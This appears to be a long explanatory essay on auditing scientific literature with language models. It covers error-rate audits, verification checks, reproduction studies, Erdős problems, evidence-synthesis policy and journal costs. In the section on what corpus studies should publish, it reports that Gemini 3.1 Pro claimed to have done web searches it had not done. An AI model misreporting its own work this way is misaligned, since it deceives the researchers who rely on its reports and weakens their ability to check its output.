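A flag doesn't prove fraud in an individual case. The model never examines a paper's data or images, and nobody can see which features produced the score. Scancar and colleagues point out that a flagged paper could be honest work that a paper mill copied, or that drew on a paper-mill article for its wording. The model could also be wrong. When GPT-5 flags a formula, the author can check it and defend it, but this model's score doesn't identify anything specific to check or defend. Three journals were already using the tool on new submissions when the study appeared, with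 people making the final decisions.

Members of the same team have since applied the model to 33,159 papers in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals. 许悦 (2026), in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍*, reported for the Chinese science site ScienceNet that the model flagged 4,085 of them (12.3%) and that other papers cited the flagged ones up to twice as often as the rest. Adam Day, founder of the scholarly data company Clear Skies, objected that earlier research had found false positives with BERT and that their effect on the new results was unclear. Adrian Barnett, an author of both studies, replied that some flagged papers might be genuine but that the sample was large enough for the overall trends to hold.

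A large sample doesn't correct systematic errors, so whether Barnett is right depends on which honest papers the model flags. Random false positives would make the two groups more alike, so the real difference in citations would be larger than the reported one. But if the model tends to flag honest papers on fashionable topics, which attract more citations anyway, false positives could create part of the reported difference.

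### What counted as an error?

The audits' headline figures can't be put in order from the healthiest field to the least healthy, because each one measures something different.

| Audit | What counted | Headline | Check on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | Any objective mistake, from a wrong cross-reference to an invalid proof | 4.7 per paper | The study's authors confirmed 263 of 316 flags |
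| Mathematics (Rivin) | An error detected by the system | 9.6% in numerical analysis | The abstract mentions none |
| Mathematics (MathArena, in Proofs and Prompts) | A counterexample to a main theorem | 5.95% major, then 1.46% | Verification of each counterexample, by unspecified means |
| Astrophysics (Handmer, in Durrett) | A claim that the model judged wrong or overstated | 872 in 659 papers | An outside expert rejected the first entry |
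| Cancer research (Scancar and colleagues) | A title and abstract that resemble those of retracted paper-mill papers | 9.9% | Tests on retracted or suspected fakes and hand-picked genuine papers |

A misnumbered equation counts as an error in the first audit and in none of the others. Bianchi and colleagues would count a true theorem with a broken proof as a mistake, but MathArena would not. A skillfully fabricated paper with no visible mistakes might pass both of those audits but fail the cancer screening, which would probably pass an honest paper with a serious miscalculation.

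A single audit can also yield an alarming or a reassuring error rate, depending on how serious a mistake must be to count. Nearly every AI paper had at least one flagged mistake, but only 27% had a potentially substantive one. Among the older mathematics papers, 64% had a counterexample, but only 6% had a major error. Nuijten and colleagues found a similar gap in psychology between papers with any inconsistent p-value and papers where the inconsistency might have mattered.

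The two audits also define serious errors differently. Bianchi and colleagues count a mistake as substantive if it could cause non-obvious confusion for a typical reader, so the wrong dataset size qualified. MathArena calls an error "major" only if a central claim needs reworking. The gap between 27% and 6% therefore doesn't establish that AI papers are less reliable than mathematics papers.

These definitions also determine how much work is needed to confirm a finding. A reader can check a counterexample without following the original proof, and can compare two numbers in a paper within a minute. But deciding whether a simulation agreed well enough with observations required someone who had already published on the question.

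## How can individual findings be checked without rereading everything?

A team with thousands of flags can start with checks that cost almost nothing and have its experts review only what those checks can't settle. The table lists seven checks, roughly from least to most expensive.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search the paper for the supporting quotation | Invented passages and numbers | Real passages that don't support the answer, and omissions |
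| Repeat the run | Answers that change by chance | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Ask a different model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes the models share |
| Ask a second model to refute the flag | Overlooked definitions and conditions | Faults in the text that both models received |
| Run the code or a proof checker | Results that don't follow from the code, gaps in proofs | Correct answers to the wrong question |
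| Ask the authors | Misunderstood terms, missing files | Errors the authors can't see or won't admit |
| Ask an independent expert | Bad interpretations, results that aren't new | Questions on which experts disagree |

The order isn't strict, because rerunning one paper's experiments can cost far more than an hour of an expert's time.

### Matching quotations and repeating the run

The easiest check is a program that searches the paper for the model's supporting quotation, but it would miss some errors. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 18 papers on how strongly calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. The models had to record each binding value and its measurement conditions, with a quotation for every entry. They usually got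 the values right, but they identified the correct preparation of the protein in only 80.7% of cases. A quotation containing the value would match the paper even if the preparation was wrong. GPT-5.5 also returned 2.7 extra entries for every one it was supposed to find, and the search would miss these too because they were real but irrelevant data.

Two of the papers were available only as scanned images, and the software that turned them into text corrupted the exponents. A quotation containing one of these errors would still match the text in a search, so it's safer to check important numbers against the page image.

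Repeating a run catches answers that vary by chance. Romanov and colleagues ran every extraction five times. Across the seven models, 76.4% of entries were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in only some runs, and 4.4% were wrong in all five. A typical run got about 11% of entries wrong, so roughly 40% of its errors were on entries that all five runs got wrong. Taking the majority answer raised average accuracy only from 89% to 91%.

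Scores for a paper's quality can be unstable too. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-written reviews of conference papers. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent model, but it gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of the papers. This is a strict test, since a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would do no better. But a team that ran the model only once couldn't tell which scores were unstable.

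### Why agreement between models can mislead

If five models each get 11% of yes-or-no answers wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority answer will be wrong about 1% of the time. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, so different models can pick up the same misconceptions. When models read a corpus, they often also receive the same badly converted PDF and the same vaguely worded question.

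A second test by Romanov and colleagues suggests how much this matters. Seven models and two reviewers with PhD-level training assessed 10 papers on brain organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain-like tissue, against 23 reporting criteria. The models were compared with the reviewers only on assessments where the two reviewers agreed. The majority answer from five runs of a single model matched the reviewers' answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the majority of three different models and 93.3% for the majority of five.

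Asking different models therefore helped more than asking the same one again. But the majority answer from the five models was still wrong 6.7% of the time, about six times as often as if their mistakes had been unrelated.

Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. When all five runs gave the same answer, it matched the reviewers' answer 93.2% of the time, compared with 65.0% after a 4–1 split and 55.2% after a 3–2 split. A split is a useful warning, but about one in 15 unanimous answers was wrong, whereas fewer than one in 10,000 would have been wrong if the runs had been independent.

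These figures are rough because they come from about 180 assessments of 10 hand-picked papers. Some of the apparent model mistakes may be mistakes that both reviewers made. In the calcium test, nearly all the models' answers differed from the published reference data on a few entries. The researchers checked and found that the reference data contained a wrong conversion factor, a wrong temperature and misassigned magnesium values. If several models' answers contradict the human answer, someone should check the paper before deciding which is right.

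Voting also can't recover an error that no model notices. In Litvak's psychology test, every system missed the same seven deletions.

### Asking a model to refute the flag

A team can give a second model the flag and tell it to look for reasons the flag is wrong, rather than ask it for a fresh opinion. The second model may find, for example, that the paper defines a supposedly undefined symbol in an appendix. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, included this step in AuditOwl, a system that compares machine learning papers with their code. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen papers, and it could retrieve code for 87 of them. After the refuting step, 609 discrepancies remained. Eleven researchers judged 120 of these and found two (1.7%) incorrect and another ten trivial.

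This error rate is much lower than in most of the error-finding tests described earlier, but the refuting step may not be the only reason. It's easier to check whether a program uses the settings stated in the paper than whether a proof works. The agent had also written small test programs to support about half of its findings. The 120 judgements don't measure how many real discrepancies the refuting step discarded. Checking a random sample of the discarded findings would give an estimate.

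The second model should preferably read the paper in a different form than the first did. In Bianchi and colleagues' audit, a second GPT-5 call did not catch a false alarm over a lost square root sign, but a page image or the LaTeX source would have shown the sign.

### When a paper's experiments won't rerun

Running a paper's code tests its findings more directly than asking another model. In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an audit of all 168 papers chosen from 23,918 submissions for oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI's system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with each paper's claims. It completed 105 reproductions, reproducing more than 40% of a paper's claims in 34 cases and more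 than 80% in only eight.

SAI, a research-review company, has a commercial interest in these results. The audit used SAI's own product, and evidence that conference reviewers miss problems could help the company find customers.

*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that 58 of 92 papers could no longer be reproduced. The 92 are papers with at least five checkable claims, and the 58 seem to be those left after subtracting the 34 that passed the 40% mark. A paper could therefore count as irreproducible even if SAI had confirmed two of its five claims. The two articles also differ on whether the 34 came from 92 papers or 105.

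SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the median paper's claims. This rose to 42% to 50% when SAI excluded experiments that it hadn't run, had stopped early or didn't have the hardware for. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the limits of the audit. SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper, more than $100,000 for each of 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive one.

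"Could not be reproduced" can mean several things, and only some of them suggest that a paper is wrong.

| What happened | What it shows about the claim |
|---|---|
| The auditor skipped the experiment, stopped early or lacked the hardware | Nothing |
| A file is missing, the software no longer works or a provider has withdrawn a model | Others can't check the claim from the released material |
| The code runs but gives a different result | The paper, the code or the auditor's set-up may be wrong, or the result may vary by chance |
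| The released files contradict the paper | The paper is probably wrong, unless the authors released the wrong files |

Four of the ICML papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. Another paper reported a table of scores from a judge model that its code didn't contain, so readers can't check the scores, though they may be correct. The strongest example of an error is a paper that advertised training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, while the released version had trained 6.31%. 程 stresses that a failed reproduction isn't evidence of fraud.

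Only 104 of the 168 papers had public code. A paper without public code can't fail a test that depends on running it, so a list of failures would penalise authors who shared their code.

A second attempt can reach a different verdict. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to use coding agents to test the major claims of every paper at the conference and record their work in public logbooks. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of them and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Another team might therefore have got the opposite result on some of SAI's successes and failures.

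Having an agent read the code first could avoid some expensive reruns. Li, Wei and colleagues built ReproRepo, a benchmark of 1,149 machine learning papers, from problems users had reported with the papers' code. Without running the code, the best agent identified at least one problem related to those reported for about 90% of papers, but it was less good at finding the exact location.

### What happened to 700 Erdős problems

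Mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant and that the file doesn't contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unproved step. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers without using "sorry".

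A Google DeepMind project found that choosing the right statement to prove can be harder than proving it. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave an agent called Aletheia 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think and checks its own answers.

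| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that passed its own verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Answers that seemed new | 5 |

The verifier made the human work manageable, but 68.5% of the answers that people could mark were fundamentally flawed. Models have improved a great deal since, so that rate is probably out of date. Mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant areas first cut the 212 answers to 27 candidates, and specialists then studied those more carefully.

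Fifty answers were technically correct but didn't solve the problem Erdős had in mind. Some problem statements on the website contained copying mistakes or left out conditions, which made them too easy. More often, Aletheia used the wrong meaning of an ambiguous term because nobody had given it the website's definitions. The website copied problem 75 accurately, but Erdős's own wording was flawed. Lean could have certified correct proofs of all 50 unintended versions.

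Eight of the 13 answers to the intended problems weren't new. Aletheia found a published solution in five cases. In the other three, it produced its own solution, and people later found an earlier one. One answer was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed not to know they had solved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues report that checking the literature and the intended meaning was the longest and hardest step. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five during this work, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* later put it at four.

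*From Solvers to Research* points out that the 13 successes among 700 problems include solutions found in the literature, and that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The success rate for proofs is therefore not 13 out of 700. The team also couldn't evaluate answers to every problem, so we don't know how many correct answers the verifier rejected.

*Bolzano* (2026) describes 3,800 automated attempts on open questions taken from research papers, and people still have to assess the results.

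### Asking the authors, then the experts

Authors can often explain what they meant by a term or supply a missing file in a few minutes. (This wasn't possible with Erdős, who died in 1996.) Sending an email takes the audit team little time, but a false alarm wastes the authors' time, so it makes sense to contact them only after the automated checks. They may defend a mistake, and if they don't reply, the flag could still be wrong.

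An independent expert has less reason to defend the paper, but experts may disagree with each other. In the organoid test, the two reviewers disagreed on 20.9% of assessments. On the criteria about how the tissue functions, they disagreed half the time, always in the same direction, because one reviewer accepted evidence that the other didn't. Seven of the 23 criteria accounted for two-thirds of all disagreements. Rewriting those seven would probably take less work than asking a third person to review every disputed answer. Better wording won't settle some disputes, however, such as the one in the astrophysics audit over how closely a simulation must match observations.

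### How much time can triage save?

In triage, people check only some findings, usually those on which models or repeated runs disagree. Disagreement is used partly because models' own confidence scores can be unreliable, as Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found with CRED.

In *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization*, Jacobson, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe Elhuyar, a system that extracts each value ten times. It drops values that appear only once or twice, sends those that appear three to five times to a person, and can accept the rest without review. They tested it with GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, on 64 papers about radiation damage in metals. People checked all fourteen data points that remained and found them correct.

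This test is small, so 14 correct answers out of 14 are compatible with an error rate as high as 23%. Only two of the data points had middling scores. The result also doesn't show how many correct values the system dropped.

The organoid results suggest that having a person check every split answer would catch a little less than half of the errors. For Claude Opus 4.7, 87% of answers were unanimous across five runs. If 6.8% of those are wrong, unanimous errors make up about 6% of all answers. If 40% of the remaining 13% are wrong, split answers add another 5%.

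The savings in time can still be large. Checking 5,000 flags at 30 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. If a team asked five models whether each flag is right and sorted the flags by the models' votes, the 25,000 extra readings would cost around $2,000, at the earlier estimate of about 8 cents a paper for GPT-6 Sol.

| Models' verdict | Flags | What people check | Hours |
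|---|---|---|---|
| At least four of five accept the flag | 3,000 | A random 300 | 150 |
| The vote is 3–2 either way | 1,000 | All 1,000 | 500 |
| At least four of five reject the flag | 1,000 | A random 200 | 100 |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,500 | 750 |

This saves 1,750 hours, and the team can use the random checks to estimate how many mistakes it misses as a result. If 21 of the 300 accepted flags checked are wrong, the error rate among accepted flags is about 7%, with a 95% interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. The 3,000 accepted flags would then include about 210 false ones, although the true number could be from about 140 to 310. If 10 of the 200 rejected flags checked are right, the team has probably discarded about 50 real errors.

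Whether 210 false flags are acceptable depends on how the team will use the results. For a corpus-wide count, it can use the random checks to correct the total statistically. But if it publishes a list of faulty papers, the list would wrongly include many sound ones. Checking the other 2,700 accepted flags would take 1,350 hours, which is most of the time saved. Triage therefore saves much more time when the team needs only a count than when it needs a list of faulty papers.

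The 300 flags have to be a random sample, like the labelled papers used to correct a count. Even if none of them is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. It may also help to sample each type of error separately, since mathematical flags failed much more often than others in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues. These checks don't cover the papers that the model never flagged, which need their own random sample.

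### What should a corpus study publish?

Companies will eventually withdraw the models behind today's corpus studies, as they did with the models used in four ICML papers. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the reading exactly, and other researchers will have to work from whatever the original team released.

The release should include the full prompts and the codebook so that readers can see whether the model and the human coders answered the same questions, which they didn't always do in Mei and colleagues' study. It should also give the exact model version, the reasoning setting, the dates of the runs and how the team accessed the model. Romanov and colleagues used ordinary chat websites and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly failed to do the web searches they asked for, and typically output false claims that it had done them. They also couldn't tell which model was answering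 in some of their literature searches. A programming interface often lets researchers request a fixed version, so it's usually a better choice for a study that others may want to repeat.

The team should release each coder's answers for the validation set as well as the agreed ones, because the agreed answers don't show which questions the coders disagreed on. It should also explain how it chose the papers and which ones it used to adjust the prompts. Without that information, others can't repeat the statistical corrections or tell whether the accuracy figures apply to the rest of the corpus.

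The most useful part of the release may be a table with a row for every answer. Each row should identify the paper, give the answer and the supporting quotation, and record the result of each check and whether a person confirmed the answer. Copyright may prevent the team from sharing the papers, but readers can often find the passage from a short quotation and a page number.

The table should also include failed calls and rejected flags. Feng and colleagues took the mathematician Terence Tao's advice and emphasised how many of Aletheia's answers had failed. They note that citing only the successes leaves out the time spent checking everything else.

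People need a way to report mistakes in the audit. Feng and colleagues sent their findings to Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, so that the entries could change there as well as in their own paper. A public list of flagged papers should name someone to handle objections and mark each flag as unconfirmed, confirmed, disputed or withdrawn. If the team withdraws a flag, it should leave the entry visible with the reason and recalculate any totals that included it, because other people may have copied the original list.

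## Has cheap reading changed how research is done?

Many researchers now use language models to read papers, but there are few good measurements of how many do so or for what purposes. Most of the evidence comes from reports of individual projects, and people are more likely to write up the ones that worked. Systematic reviews are an exception, because many journals ask authors to declare their use of AI, and other researchers can count those declarations.

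### What may a review team leave to a model?

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which publish systematic reviews or support them, issued a common policy on AI. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) explains that authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's methods or integrity. People must oversee the AI's work, and the authors remain responsible for the findings. They must also declare any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as deciding whether a study qualifies or extracting its results. They generally don't have to declare help with spelling or grammar.

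The declaration should name the tool, its version and the dates of use, and give evidence that the tool works well enough for that review. Published tests on similar material may be enough. If they aren't, the team may have to run its own test, which can take weeks even when having a model read the papers costs only a few dollars. Flemyng and colleagues acknowledge that the effort may outweigh the gain.

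In some reviews, adding a model could improve on current practice. People who need an answer quickly often have one person screen the abstracts, and Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single screener wrongly excludes 13% of the relevant studies. Suppose a model finds 90% of the relevant studies, and the team keeps anything that either the person or the model selects. If their misses were unrelated, the team would lose 1.3% of them. The real gain would be smaller, since a badly written abstract can mislead both.

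More detailed guidance followed in March 2026, under the name Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). Cochrane has published its five levels of recommendation:

| Recommendation | What a team may do with the model's output |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use it directly, allowing for known limitations and biases |
| Human verification required | Use it after a person has checked it, which usually means reading all of it |
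| Requires validation within the review | Use it if a test within the same review shows that it performs well enough |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Take ideas from it, or add it to the established method |
| Not acceptable for use | Nothing, because its limitations are too serious |

The level depends on the task as well as the tool. For example, a team may use an AI agent to get a sense of the literature, but not to run the formal search that determines which studies the review can include. A person must verify any review question or protocol that a chatbot drafts. According to Cochrane Canada's *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, a brief justification is enough for tools in the "acceptable" category, while teams whose use of AI requires human verification must also describe how they verified the output.

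Cochrane is also testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, in real reviews. It chose them from 48 submissions and expected results in late 2026. Many earlier evaluations came from the tools' makers, according to Knowledgespeak. According to Cochrane's *Right tool, right job*, the team set thresholds for screening, extraction and usability in advance, and will stop using a tool that misses them. One threshold is the 3% limit on major extraction errors in Gartlehner's trial.

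### Nine in ten used it for the writing

*Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 systematic reviews whose authors declared using AI or other automation. In 173 of them (92%), the authors reported using it only for writing, such as proofreading or improving the flow of the text. In the other 15, they may have used it for some of the research. Only two of the 188 reviews disclosed their prompts.

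The 92% probably overstates how dominant writing was. Bastounis and colleagues found the reviews by searching for phrases such as "Declaration of Generative AI", which journals usually place at the end of an article. A team that used a model to screen abstracts might describe it in the methods section instead, and the search would miss that review. About 70% of the reviews appeared in journals that Elsevier publishes or supports, so they may also reflect one publisher's disclosure rules. The sample contains only reviews with a declaration, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all systematic reviews use AI.

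The data are also old. The search took place in May 2025, and among the reviews with usable dates, the median time from registering a protocol to submitting the paper was 267 days. Many teams must have planned their reviews in 2024 or earlier, when models were less accurate and cost far more, so the same count today might be quite different.

Surveys of individual researchers show a similar pattern. Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* describes a *Nature* survey of 5,000 academics in which 28% had used AI to edit their own papers. Around 8% had used it to write a first draft, translate a paper or summarise other people's articles for use in their own. Summarising articles in this way is still a much more limited use than asking the same 20 questions of every paper in a field.

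One reason for slow adoption may be that the tools don't always save time overall. AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of AI search tools, finds that the tools can reduce the initial work of searching and screening. But some miss more of the relevant studies, and writing prompts and verifying answers can use up the time saved.

### Finding answers that already existed

Mathematicians have used models to find old results that specialists had overlooked. In October 2025, the Columbia University mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing the online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős when he saw that Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. In the past he would have searched Google until he found a solution, but this time he used ChatGPT, which gave him a reference straight away. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing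 solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*.

By early 2026, a page started by Terence Tao showed that AI tools had helped move about 100 of the 1,179 problems in the Erdős problems database into the "solved" column. Most of that help was literature search. This is better evidence of a change in practice than most, because it comes from a public list that existed before people began using the tools. But the list is unusual because solutions to its minor problems are easy to lose. According to Scientific American, they are rarely worth submitting to a journal and rarely get cited. Literature search would find fewer forgotten solutions in a field that keeps better track of its results.

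Searches like Sawhney's are much cheaper than full-corpus reading, since the model can stop once it finds an answer. A success is also easy to confirm, because a mathematician can check whether the cited paper solves the problem. A failed search is much less informative, because there may be no solution to find, or ChatGPT may not have reached the paper that contains it.

### Lists of open problems

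A failed search matters more when its result is recorded in a database. OpenConjecture is a dataset of unproved conjectures taken from new arXiv papers. A model judges whether each one is still open. The first release, in early 2026, had 890 conjectures from about six weeks of papers. Collecting them by hand would have been tedious but possible. Keeping their status up to date is harder, because a proof may appear years later in a paper that calls the conjecture something else.

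One way to handle this is to publish the uncertainty. *TCS500 benchmark*, by Koucký and Rozhoň, lists problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026 and gives the probability that each now has a public solution. It labels a problem "likely open" below 10%, "public solution likely" above 90%, and "uncertain" in between, so users can see which entries need an expert's attention.

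ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses models' pairwise comparisons to rank problems by importance. It includes separately dated status notes for only 148 of the 500, and warns that the list isn't a fresh review of the literature. Ranking the problems with models was apparently easier than checking which ones had already been solved.

Left to Solve is far larger, with 57,410 problems for people's AI agents to attempt. According to its description, 1,939 of them (3.4%) are already stated in the language of the proof checker Lean. Lean checks whether a submitted proof is valid, which removes most of the work of refereeing, but people still have to check that each formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

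### How quickly are open problems falling?

Cheap reading also makes it easier to ask questions about a whole field. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, then counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade, which undermines the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

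*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an older count by AI Impacts, gives some idea of how unusual this is. It used conjectures that people had found on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. The time to a proof fitted a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, about 21 of 100 open problems would be solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, starting at about one every 17 months. Thirty-two in six months is roughly 90 times as fast. The two lists contain different problems, and AI Impacts warns that its data are probably biased, but neither point comes close to explaining the gap.

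The exact figure of 32 depends on how one counts mentions. If the count includes papers that appeared after a problem was solved, the publicity could push that problem into the top 100. A text search can easily count "Riemann hypothesis", but many conjectures have several names, and "Erdős's conjecture" could mean any of hundreds. A language model can use the surrounding text to tell them apart, though it will sometimes be wrong. A ranking by mentions alone isn't evidence that a model read the papers, since a simple search program can also produce one.

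METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) is a clearer case of AI doing the reading. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had agents collect and analyse every data source it could find on the pace of discovery in software security, mathematics and algorithms. Its staff audited the results but still expect some mistakes. METR found a sharp acceleration in reports of software vulnerabilities, a probable one in mathematics and no clear one in the efficiency of algorithms.

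The agents could assemble these series cheaply, but the underlying records weren't suitable for the purpose. METR dated each solution to an Erdős problem by the publication year of the paper cited for it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of these problems, warns against doing this. METR therefore calls the result very weak evidence until someone dates the solutions properly by going through the history of each problem.

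### Five flags, all of them real

Other researchers are using models to check published papers in their own areas. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, reports trying this on a few dozen papers. The model flagged a mistake in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed that all five mistakes were real. Some involved counterexamples to published theorems.

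One of the five was Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, whose last section contains a delicate calculation that had been a worry for some time. According to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol's report, the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes certain functions, but the theorem still seems to hold once the description is corrected. A co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier without the model's help, so the case is a useful, though unplanned, test of the model.

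Five correct flags out of five is a small sample, compatible with a precision as low as 48%, so it doesn't show that flags of this kind are nearly always right. Nor does it measure recall, as Castillo-Ramirez points out. There's some reason to think the model missed many errors. MathArena's search for counterexamples found at least a minor error in about 36% of papers posted before August 2026, which would be around 15 papers in a set of 40. The papers and methods differ, and a model that hasn't been told to look for counterexamples may not report minor errors. Still, the absence of a flag from a quick check is only weak evidence that a paper is correct.

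Michael Rozynski, a reader of the post, suggested another reason models miss errors. They learn from a literature that contains mistakes, so they may accept an error that many papers repeat. Another reader, Daniel Tan, replied that developers also train models against automated checkers and human corrections, which should remove some of those errors. Neither offered data. A simple test would be to plant widely repeated errors and obscure ones in the same set of papers and compare how often models miss each kind.

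### A literature that anyone can correct

These examples support the optimistic view that the published literature is becoming a dataset anyone can query and correct. Until recently, newcomers who wanted to know whether a theorem was sound needed to know experts they could ask. Castillo-Ramirez writes that experts in mathematics know of many mistakes that nobody has written down. Journals rarely publish corrections, so faulty papers stay unchanged and outsiders keep citing them. A student with a $20 subscription to a language model can now find some of those mistakes without knowing any experts.

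The case for using language models to read the literature is strongest for flags such as counterexamples, which a mathematician can often confirm in minutes. The model doesn't have to be reliable for this, because even if half of its flags were wrong, spending a few minutes checking each one would still be a very efficient way to find false theorems.

Castillo-Ramirez would like each paper to have a public record of reported mistakes, showing which ones someone has confirmed and which the authors have fixed. Journals could also offer an AI check at submission and have referees look at any concrete objections.

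### Who pays for a flag?

The opposing view is that experts' time is the main constraint, and that reading never was. Someone can cheaply flag a possible mistake and leave an expert to spend time checking it. At the cost and flag rate in Bianchi and colleagues' audit of AI papers, someone could spend under $500 on 1,000 papers and email their authors about 4,700 supposed mistakes. If the authors spent half an hour on each, that would take 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work. If 83% of the flags were correct, about 400 of those hours would be spent on false alarms.

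If each flag took five minutes, the total would be under 400 hours, and most of that time would be spent on real errors. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists therefore depends on which kinds of flags they have in mind. Optimists tend to discuss counterexamples and arithmetic. Pessimists fear something more like the astrophysics audit, in which an expert had to judge whether a simulation matched observations closely enough. The optimists are right about much of mathematics, but in most empirical fields only some of the important errors are so easy to confirm.

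Text has become cheaper to produce, so there is also more of it to check. In METR's data, the number of combinatorics papers on arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, after averaging 368 a month in 2025. The number of qualified referees can't have doubled in that time. DSHR's Blog's *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026) compares the effect on journals to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle.

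Editors could once save time by rejecting badly written papers. De Vaan and colleagues studied preprints and found that good writing is no longer a sign of quality in papers written with language models. The relationship has reversed, and polished, complex prose often accompanies work that journals don't accept. Evaluators therefore face more papers, including weak ones "that look really good on the outside", as De Vaan says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026).

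*How AI could slow scientific progress* makes the same argument about science as a whole. It argues that progress has slowed even though the number of published papers doubles every 12 years and the largest research-funding countries quadrupled their spending between 2000 and 2021. On this view, using AI to produce more papers is like widening a road that leads to a toll booth. The comparison fits tools that write papers, but it's less clear that it fits tools that check them, which could in principle ease the delay at the booth if people can trust their results without repeating the work.

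### Slower, worse and more expensive?

Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, doesn't think cheap reading has changed how research is done. Thorp's July 2026 editorial is titled "AI in scientific publishing: Slower, worse, and more expensive". A separate piece, *Hating and loving AI in 2026* (Thorp, 2026), describes the expense and work involved from an editor's point of view. Journals already use software to look for problems in submissions, and Thorp agrees that it makes their papers better. But the journal has to pay for the licence, and someone has to interpret each report and deal with any problems it identifies. Thorp has to ask for the money and reports no savings.

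AI could make papers better and publishing worse if AI checks improve the papers that well-funded journals accept, while AI-written submissions lower the quality of what journals receive. Journals that can't afford the checks would then receive worse submissions without the benefit of checking.

In Huxiu's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026), Zhao Bin of Fudan University responds to the editorial. He accepts that invented citations and heavier checking are real problems, but makes ten objections to Thorp's explanation of them. Among other things, he argues that the faults of current models needn't be permanent, since early websites and preprint servers also had serious problems that people later reduced. He also argues that fraud and careless work existed long before AI because universities reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, and he thinks reforming those incentives would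 do more good than restricting the tools.

Zhao's strongest objection is that the editorial gives no figures. It doesn't report how much rejection rates have risen, how often the screening tools raise false alarms or how many hours they save editors at the first stage. Without those numbers, nobody outside the journal can tell whether the extra cost is 2% or 50%. The editor-in-chief's account of the budget is still evidence, since few people would know better whether costs have risen, but it covers only one publisher, with unusually high standards and very many submissions.

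Zhao also complains that the editorial leaves out the labour AI saves elsewhere in research, which may be far greater than the labour it adds for publishers. That could easily be true, although Zhao gives no figures either, but it doesn't answer Thorp's complaint about who bears the burden. If a biologist saves a month on a paper and an editor spends an extra afternoon checking it, science as a whole is better off, but the journal still has to find the editor's time. The optimists could concede that and propose that authors, funders or the AI companies cover the cost of checking.

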